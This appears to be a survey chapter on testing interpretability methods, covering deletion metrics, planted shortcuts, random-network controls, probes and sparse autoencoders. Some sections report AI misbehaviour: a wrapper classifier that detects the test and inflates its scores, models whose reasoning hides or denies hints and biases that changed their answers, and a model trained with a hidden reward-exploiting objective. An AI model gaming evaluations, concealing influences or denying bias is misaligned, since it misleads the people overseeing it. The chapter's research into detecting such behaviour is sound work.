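Hase and colleagues train a single model on each text and a copy of it that has the same label but is missing 50% to 95% of its words, chosen at random. Because the model has seen texts with missing words, a researcher can test explanations of its individual predictions without retraining it. This training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words, and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

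Comprehensiveness also fell. LIME's score on BoolQ, for instance, went from 0.52 to 0.36. Hase and colleagues take such falls as a sign that unnatural texts had inflated the earlier scores. They are probably partly right, but a model trained on fragments may also have learned to rely on more words, so deleting a few would really affect its output less.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses the same kind of training to run the recursive test of Madsen and colleagues without retraining, and checks at each step that the masked text still resembles the model's training data. The approach is attractive for anyone about to train a classifier, but it doesn't help explain a model already in use, because the specially trained version is a different model. Basu and Chakraborty therefore prefer replacement words, which leave the model unchanged.

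### Searching for the best-scoring words

A researcher who judges explanations by comprehensiveness can search directly for the set of words that maximises it. Hase and colleagues start from ten random sets, make small changes to each, and keep a change only if the score improves. Limited to about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, this search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.73 on BoolQ, against 0.52 for LIME. Even random search, which guesses sets and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

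This result counts less against LIME than it seems to, because the random search was optimising the score and LIME wasn't. Searching also doesn't solve the problem of unnatural texts. On SNLI, the search found fragments on which ordinary models were slightly more confident than on the full text (a sufficiency of −0.02). For models trained on masked texts, the best sufficiency it found was 0.14. Apparently, some odd fragments make ordinary models very confident, and a search will find them. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend searching only after masked training. Anyone who does this also needs another test, because a good deletion score isn't independent evidence for words that were chosen using that score.

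### Bias, gaming and comparisons between models

A milder form of this circularity affects ordinary comparisons. *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* (Liu, Meng et al., 2020) sorts six attribution methods into three groups by how they define importance, and derives a metric from each definition. On three datasets, methods tended to do best under the metric that shared their definition. Gradients did best when the metric made a small change to the words' embeddings, gradient times input and integrated gradients did best when it set embeddings to zero, and attention did best when it blocked attention weights.

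LIME works by removing words, so its good results in ERASER's deletion tests are partly to be expected. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of how removing attention layers affects explanations, chose LIME and SHAP partly because such methods tend to do well on faithfulness tests, and then measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This is reasonable for comparing models before and after the layers are removed, but the results would be weak evidence that LIME and SHAP are better than gradients. A metric and a method can share a definition because it is right, but authors then have to defend that definition, including, for a deletion test, the assumption that words contribute more or less independently.

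In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how far someone could deliberately raise the scores. They wrapped a classifier in a second model that detects whether a text is intact, consists only of marked words, or has had its marked words removed. For intact texts, the wrapper passes on the original prediction. For marked words alone, it reports full confidence in the label, and for texts with those words removed, it reports zero confidence. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing accuracy on the task or the explanations of intact reviews. Random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper.

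The wrapped classifier can be considered a new model whose confidence does collapse when the marked words are deleted, but this happens because it detects the test. Hardly any author would build such a wrapper, and the experiment gives no reason to suspect that published scores are fraudulent. It shows that a score can depend almost entirely on how a model treats texts that no user will ever send it. A developer who trains a model to have high comprehensiveness could produce the same effect by accident.

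Comparisons between models have a separate flaw. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate it with two models that add up four features, each present in the input:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4.$$

The coefficients are the true importance scores, so a method that reports them is perfectly faithful to both models. Removing the features of $f_1$ one at a time, from most to least important, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the total drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The explanation of $f_2$ gets a better score only because $f_2$ relies mainly on one feature.

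Real models differ even more. On short Yelp reviews, the highest comprehensiveness any ranking of the words could reach was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared such scores across models.

They suggest finding the lowest and highest possible score for each text and rescaling:

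$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}.$$

Both toy models then score 1. An exact search has to try every order of the words, so they use an approximate one, which still took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on BERT. Normalising changed the ranking of models considerably but mostly preserved the ranking of methods within a model. On news articles, the rank correlation between old and new comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Normalising is therefore necessary for an author who claims that a new classifier is easier to explain than an old one, but probably not for one who compares two methods on a single film-review classifier.

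### Deletion tests on large language models

Generated text often has no single label whose probability could fall. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes whole sentences from the prompt, the most important first, and measures how likely Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models are to still produce their original answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) works without access to probabilities. The model writes a new text from the altered prompt, and a second model judges whether the new text still implies the original sentence.

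In the second study, removing the important sentences had a limited effect under every attribution method, because the model could write plausible text from memory. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider deletion unsuitable for large language models partly for this reason. They add that unnatural text may provoke a refusal, which would look like a large effect. This is a valid concern, and researchers should count refusals separately. The argument about memory is weaker, because if a model answers from memory, the words in the prompt didn't matter much. A small effect is then the right result and shouldn't be blamed on the attribution method.

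Some researchers soften the deletion instead of removing words outright. They zero out each word's embedding at random, with a probability that depends on its importance score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with generally higher scores then keeps more words in the sufficiency test, and so may look better without ranking them any better. If one method's scores average 0.2 and another's 0.6, the test keeps about 20% of the words for the first and 60% for the second. Their remedy is to raise each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$:

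$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. They then repeat the test for different values of $\pi$. On Llama and Mistral models, their own attribution method did well on the comprehensiveness version, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

High raw scores are easy to misread. Basu and Chakraborty also applied deletion tests to the written reasoning steps of ten large models on six tasks. They compared a comprehensiveness threshold of 0.5 with their own test against random deletions. The two methods disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these the explanation passed the threshold but failed the random-deletion test. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on commonsense questions, yet its explanations beat random deletions only 19% of the time.

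## Tests in which the correct explanation is known in advance

Deletion tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows which words the model used. An experimenter can remove much of this uncertainty by planting a cause, such as a word that always decides the label. After confirming that the model uses it, the experimenter can check whether the interpretability method identifies it.

The test means little unless researchers confirm that the model uses the planted word. If a method doesn't mark the word, the method may have missed it, or the model may never have learned to use it, in which case the method was right to leave it out. A success can also mislead, because some methods might mark any odd-looking word whether or not the model relies on it.

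### A nonsense word in film reviews

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an attribution method can find a word that decides the film-review classifier's output. The researcher copies a fifth of the training reviews and inserts either "zorvex" or "blintag" at a random position in each copy. The researcher labels copies with "zorvex" positive and copies with "blintag" negative, regardless of the review's content, then trains a new classifier on the originals and the copies.

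To confirm that the classifier uses the nonsense words, the researcher replaces "zorvex" with "blintag" in 1,000 new reviews. In "The plot is dull but the acting is superb zorvex", this swap lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.98 to 0.03, while replacing "superb" with "awful" lowers it only to 0.95. A faithful method should therefore rank "zorvex" above "superb". Both nonsense words appeared in the training data, so the swap also avoids the main weakness of deletion, which is that it can produce text unlike that data.

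Now suppose the swap changes the prediction in only 600 of the 1,000 reviews, perhaps because training was too short. The method ranks "zorvex" first in 570 of those 600 and in 20 of the other 400. Its score is 59% over all the reviews, but 95% over the 600 in which the classifier demonstrably used the word. Without the swaps, the researcher would have seen only the 59% and blamed the method for the classifier's failure to learn the rule. A random ranking of the ten words in the example would put "zorvex" first 10% of the time.

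### Artificial shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran this kind of test on two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one made-up token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another token also appeared in the text. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat every text containing one of these tokens as a special case.

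They then tested the models on texts whose labels only the shortcut could predict. Models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than guessing, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the models trained with the shortcut were otherwise normal classifiers.

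The table shows precision on the longer film reviews. Precision here is the share of planted tokens that appear at the top of a method's ranking, meaning first place for a single token and the top two places for a pair. Each cell gives the result for an LSTM (a recurrent network) and then for BERT.

| Method | One token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.50 / 0.87 | 0.52 / 0.96 |
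| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.59 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.81 / 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.71 |

With a single token and the LSTM, the test cannot distinguish between the methods. With two tokens, gradient size is the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM, where it typically finds only one of the two. An author who tested only one of these models could recommend a method that works poorly on the other.

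Small details of a method can also affect its results. The gradient for a word is a vector with one number for each dimension of the word's embedding, and a researcher has to reduce it to a single score. The BERT results in the first row of the table use the vector's length, $\lVert\nabla_{x_i}f\rVert_2$. Using the mean of the numbers instead gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46 across all the datasets and shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the mean, found single-token shortcuts only 12–13% of the time. However, Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

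### Mixed documents and answer sentences

Planting a shortcut requires training a new model. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, found a way to test methods on an existing classifier. They shuffled the sentences of a test set and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If the classifier assigns a hybrid document to, say, the electronics newsgroup, a method scores a hit when the word it ranks highest comes from a sentence originally posted there.

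On newsgroup posts with an LSTM, a random word scored 22% and gradient size scored 25%. LIMSSE, a version of LIME that fits its linear model to short stretches of the text, scored 83%. Restaurant and other business reviews were a much less sensitive test because they had only two labels and a random word scored about 70%.

Nobody confirmed which sentence the classifier had used, which weakens the test. Poerner and colleagues discarded documents whose predicted label matched none of the ten sentences, but a classifier can still predict a matching label because of a sentence with a different label. For example, a sentence from a negative review may contain praise. If the classifier reacts to that praise, a faithful method marks it and is scored as wrong. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute scores unreliable but defend the comparison between methods. Their defense is reasonable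 if the errors affect all methods about equally, but they didn't test that.

They also used grammar as a source of known answers. A network that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural should rely on the subject, even when other nouns come between it and the verb. LIMSSE, which did best on hybrid documents, found the subject only 67% of the time with an LSTM, hardly better than always choosing the last word before the verb (66%). It uses no more than six words at a time, so it can't connect a verb to a distant subject.

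Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, took their known explanations from question-answering datasets. Their classifiers take a question and a passage and predict whether the passage contains the answer. When a classifier correctly predicts that it does, the most important sentence should be the one with the answer in it. For one of the two classifiers, a simple gradient method picked that sentence in 75% of Wikipedia passages, against 58% for LIME and 25% for a random choice. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, which was run with only 100 altered copies of each passage instead of its usual 5,000 because the full version would have taken an estimated 200 days.

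Rychener and colleagues checked whether the classifier used the answer sentence. Removing that sentence lowered the probability of "yes" by 0.62 on average, while removing everything else lowered it by only 0.03, so they concluded that their known answers were accurate. But they also report that this classifier's probability changed by either 0 or 1 in each case, which means it still predicted "yes" in about 38% of passages without the answer sentence. In those passages it must have been able to rely on something else, and a method that marked another sentence may have been right. Scoring only the passages in which the prediction changed would largely fix this problem.

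### Hints in the prompt

A planted cause can also test a model's written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put biasing features into prompts, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answer was always option A. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning almost never mentioned it. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

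Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints towards the same wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured this option. If the model switched to it, Young counted the answer as influenced and had a language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

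$$\text{acknowledgment rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{influenced answers}}.$$

The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint, with models acknowledging 79.4% of hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those in which the model had supposedly given the same answer before. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Readers therefore learn little about a model from a single rate unless they also know the wording of the hints.

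The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study, scored the same 10,276 influenced answers in three ways. A search for key phrases gave a rate of 74.4%, the same search followed by a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and a single, stricter model gave 69.7%.

Showing that the hint caused the switch is harder, because models often change their answers when asked again. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models the correct answer as a hint on problems they had got wrong, and kept the cases in which they switched to it without mentioning the hint. When the models tried those problems once more without the hint, they solved 59% of them. In some of these cases, then, the hint probably made no difference, and the model was right not to mention it. Counting such cases as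 unfaithful overstates how unfaithful the model is.

Researchers can reduce this error in several ways. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses wrong hints on questions that the model answers correctly without them, and makes the questions open-ended so that a random guess is unlikely to match the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, uses clues to the right answer, but only on maths problems that the model failed in all ten attempts without a clue. Researchers can also estimate the error by running the questions again without the hint. If the hinted answer appears on 20% of questions with the hint and on 5% without it, about a quarter of the apparently influenced answers may be due to chance.

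*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) makes this comparison for 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With simple hints, the rate at which each model followed the hint without mentioning it was higher than the rate at which it gave the hinted answer by chance. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the models had to calculate what the hint was, the difference was never more than 5 points, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the calculation. METR had found much the same with earlier models. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, it found only three in which a model might have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. However, it needed a rather unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues.

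Most of these tests put the hint in the user's message, but a model that works as an agent also reads emails, notes and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. Every model recorded this less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the same cue arrived through a tool instead of the user's message. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, although all 11 models given a separate reading test identified the preference more than 80% of the time. Some answers probably matched by luck, since each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem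 by counting an answer only if the model had taken no firm position without the cue.

Hints are also becoming less useful as a test, because recent models often ignore them. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for influences that come from the models themselves. The researchers asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. Some prompts said that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad one otherwise, and other prompts reversed this rule. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold led to the good donation. Qwen models often explained that they were aiming for the good donation, while Claude models tended to insist that their estimates were unbiased.

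### What an unmentioned hint shows

Suppose a language model calls a film review positive, then changes its answer to negative when the prompt adds that a famous critic thinks the review is negative. The model writes, "The plot is dull, so the review is negative." This reasoning omits the critic's influence, so it would mislead anyone who took it to be complete. But the review does call the plot dull, and the model may have used that word. Perhaps the critic's opinion made it give the complaint more weight. The test shows that the reasoning is incomplete, but further evidence is needed to show that the complaint about the plot played no part in the answer.

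Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make this argument in general terms. A model's computation is spread over many components, and a short text has to leave most of it out. They tested whether reasoning that omitted a hint still affected the answer. Let $x$ be the question without the hint, $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it, $c_h$ the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer. The effect of the reasoning alone is

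$$p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

This value averaged above zero for all three small models and all three tasks when the hint was a professor's opinion, so the text influenced the answer rather than only justifying a decision already made. The text could still be false, because a persuasive but false argument for the hinted answer would also raise that answer's probability.

They also sampled each answer many times and counted how often at least one of $k$ attempts mentioned the hint. For one model, the figure came close to 90% with 16 attempts. They take the rise with $k$ as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful, but the figure would rise in either case. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so with probability $1-0.87^{16}$, or about 89%. A user normally sees only one attempt. The result shows that this model could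 mention the hint, but it is weak evidence that what the other attempts did say was accurate.

Betley and colleagues distinguish reasoning that doesn't mention a bias from reasoning that denies it, because a denial is more serious than an omission. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then revised the figure to 36 million, repeatedly calling its estimates honest. One run like this could be a coincidence, but if the estimates also shift systematically when the rule is reversed, the claim that the bet has no influence is false for the runs as a whole.

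A model that mentions a hint has disclosed one influence on its answer, but the rest of its reasoning may still be inaccurate.

### Known circuits and hidden objectives

To test methods for studying a model's internals, researchers need to plant a known mechanism in the model. Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might compute what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Because researchers write the program themselves, they know which components carry out each step and can check whether a circuit-finding method recovers them. But the compiled weights are much tidier than those of a trained model, which may make the circuit unusually easy or hard to find.

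Gupta and colleagues (2024) created *InterpBench* to make such models more realistic. They train a transformer to follow a chosen program internally. During training, they replace a component's activation with its value from another input, and reward the model if its output changes as the program predicts. They also train components outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. Building the model therefore includes confirming that it uses the planted mechanism. This confirmation is never perfect, because training only approximates the program, and a component that should be idle may keep a small effect. Researchers use the same idea to test sparse autoencoders on artificial features and to assess evaluation metrics.

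In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) used a less precise known explanation, which was that the model aimed to exploit flaws in the systems that score models during training. They taught a language model about supposed flaws of this kind, then trained it to exploit some of them. To confirm that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits, they checked that it also exploited flaws it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective, and three of them found it.

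This is much closer to how people would want to use interpretability, but it is a weaker test of any one method. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with searches of the training data and ordinary questioning of the model, so their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. The team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data. The result shows that such an investigation can work, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often it would.

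### Do the results carry over to natural causes?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted causes are simpler than natural ones. A planted word like "Zorvex" decides the label every time, whereas an ordinary classifier may combine dozens of weak cues, and a method that finds the planted word may miss those cues. Bastings and colleagues' results support this objection. Gradient times input found every one-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision on long film reviews fell to 0.35 when the shortcut needed a second token. A perfect score on nonsense words is therefore little reason to trust the method on sarcasm.

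Similarly, good faithfulness results for written reasoning on one set of influences did not carry over to another. Anthropic's own reports on recent Claude models describe the faithfulness of their reasoning as high overall, but Betley and colleagues found undisclosed biases in the same models on most of the tasks they tested.

Failure on a planted cause usually seems informative, even when the case is easy. If a method can't find the one word that decides every label, a developer has little reason to use it on harder problems. The test is therefore better for ruling methods out than for approving them. But a planted word can be difficult in its own way. Poerner and colleagues note that a plain gradient underestimates an input that has already pushed part of the network to its limit, where a small further change has no effect. A word that always fixes the label might well do this, so a method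 could fail on it and still do better on ordinary words.

Researchers can narrow the gap by planting causes more like the ones they expect to find. They could use a common word instead of a nonsense one, or make it predict the label only 80% of the time. Sometimes they can use a cause that is already known instead of planting one. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A researcher could change the 3 to a 9, keep the reviews in which the prediction flips, and check whether the method ranks the number first.

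## Control tasks and random baselines

Besides testing whether a method can find a planted cause, researchers need to know whether it finds things that aren't there. In a null control, they run the same analysis where there is nothing to find, for instance on a model with random weights, and compare the result with the one from the real model. If the two look equally good, the real result is no evidence for the claim, because the method would have produced it even with nothing to find.

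Suppose an attribution method marks "but", "acting" and "superb" for the trained film-review classifier, and marks the same three words after a researcher replaces all the classifier's weights with random numbers. The random classifier has learned nothing about praise, so the method must be responding to something that doesn't depend on training, perhaps the length or rarity of the words. Its heat-map is therefore weak evidence of what the trained classifier learned.

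### Random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the heat-map at each step. In a second test, they trained a new model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heat-maps with those of a model trained on the true labels.

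Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave the same heat-map no matter how many layers were random. Its heat-maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. This helps explain why people found them convincing, since a person would also look at the outline of a bird.

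Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible in their heat-maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With signs included, however, the rank correlation with the original heat-map fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the input remains visible whatever the weights are. Anyone who runs this test on text should decide beforehand whether the sign of a word's score is part of the explanation.

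Passing the test proves little, because a method that returned fresh random scores for every model would also pass. Failing it is more serious, but the task may be at fault. If a picture contains a single object, a faithful heat-map of a trained model and a heat-map of a random one may both highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, as did plain gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results depend on how researchers draw the random weights. A fairer test for text might use reviews that judge the plot and the acting differently, with one classifier trained on each judgement. If a review called the plot dull and the acting superb, a good method should highlight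 "dull" for the plot classifier and "superb" for the acting classifier.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe needs a different control because it is itself a trained classifier. Given enough examples, it can learn the usual part of speech of each word even if the activations contain little more than the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can do this. They gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Superb" might always be a verb and "the" always a number. Since no rule of grammar connects these tags, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

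$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose one probe scores 0.97 on real tags and 0.93 on random ones, and another scores 0.95 and 0.70. Their selectivities are 0.04 and 0.25. The first probe is slightly more accurate, but it can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so we would expect it to score highly whether or not the activations represent part of speech. The second is much worse at memorising, so its 0.95 is better evidence that part of speech is easy to extract from the activations. The first probe's score on random tags shows that it could have memorised the real ones, but doesn't prove that it did.

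The real figures are similar. Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, an early model that represents words in context. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Shrinking the probe network barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made it far more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. Which layer looked better also depended on the measure. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may exist only because word identity is easier to decode there.

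*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a control but objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for new words. The two tasks therefore differ in more than the presence of grammar, which makes the difference in accuracy between them harder to interpret.

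*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity seemed misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This was the lowest selectivity in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random task, so the control score depends only on the probe. But a probe can reproduce a word's random tag only if it can identify the word from the activations, which is easier with some activations than others. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or models.

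*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of subtracting control-task accuracy. If a probe has to memorise the labels, the message is long even if the probe ends up accurate, so researchers don't have to tune the probe's size to make the result meaningful.

### The dead salmon and the random BERT

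In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 200 pairs of unrelated variables for correlation at the usual 5% level, about ten will look significant by chance.

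*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and reports a similar result for BERT. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then split each layer's activations into principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and correlated every component with the sentiment label. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than one might expect from an untrained network.

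The researchers deliberately left out a correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after one. The probe's success is a harder problem because such a correction would not remove it. A random network can produce a result well above chance because its input already contains useful information, so its result should be compared with those of other random networks rather than with chance.

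Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a significance test, which they also make part of a wider reporting workflow. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the result for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher randomises the network $B$ times, repeats the whole analysis each time to get $T_1,\dots,T_B$, and computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network's own result, so $B=20$ gives 21 results. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, each result would be equally likely to be the largest, and the trained network would come first with a probability of 1/21, or about 0.048. Twenty random networks are just enough to reach the 5% level. If one of them did as well as the trained network, the p-value would rise to 2/21, or about 0.095. With $B=100$, the smallest possible p-value is about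 0.0099, and the result would still be significant at the 5% level if up to four random networks matched the trained one.

They applied the test to three probing results, with 100 random networks each. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. This is probably because random embeddings still give each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence roughly records which words occur in it, and a probe can learn that "superb" goes with praise. The probes' accuracy alone was therefore no evidence that training had made sentiment easier to extract. This doesn't show that BERT has no information about sentiment. The difference from the random networks grew in later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

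For part of speech, only the middle layers stayed significantly above the random networks. The third test, which gave a more positive result, used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. This comparison with the null control shows that the later layers contribute to the model's representation of geography.

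### Random transformers and sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. They scored each feature by having a language model describe it from texts that activated it, then use the description to tell correctly marked examples from wrongly marked ones. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

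The score measures whether features respond consistently to the text, which doesn't require a trained model. It fell to about chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Most features of the random models responded to one or a few particular tokens, at every layer. A feature that responds only to the word "superb" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A simple measure of this spread separated trained from random models where the usual score did not.

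Random models may have such tidy features because they preserve sparse structure already present in the text. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of features, $x=Dz$, with most entries of $z$ equal to zero. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix $W$ produces $WDz$, an equally sparse combination of different directions, so the structure is preserved without any training. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

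Other results are more favourable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that Bricken and colleagues found that such scores did separate trained from random one-layer models, and that the gap was wider in Heap and colleagues' own smaller models than in their large ones. SAEs also found far more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that rare words often match distinct concepts in language, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the result valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. That explanation does little to defend SAEs against Heap and colleagues, who were criticising the scores and explicitly do not claim that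 SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. They then tested whether four SAE designs could recover the features. Each SAE had a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, so the settings were as favourable as possible.

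When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the reconstructions from all four designs captured 71% of the variance in the activations. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none, although their reconstructions still captured about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of one another, but TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

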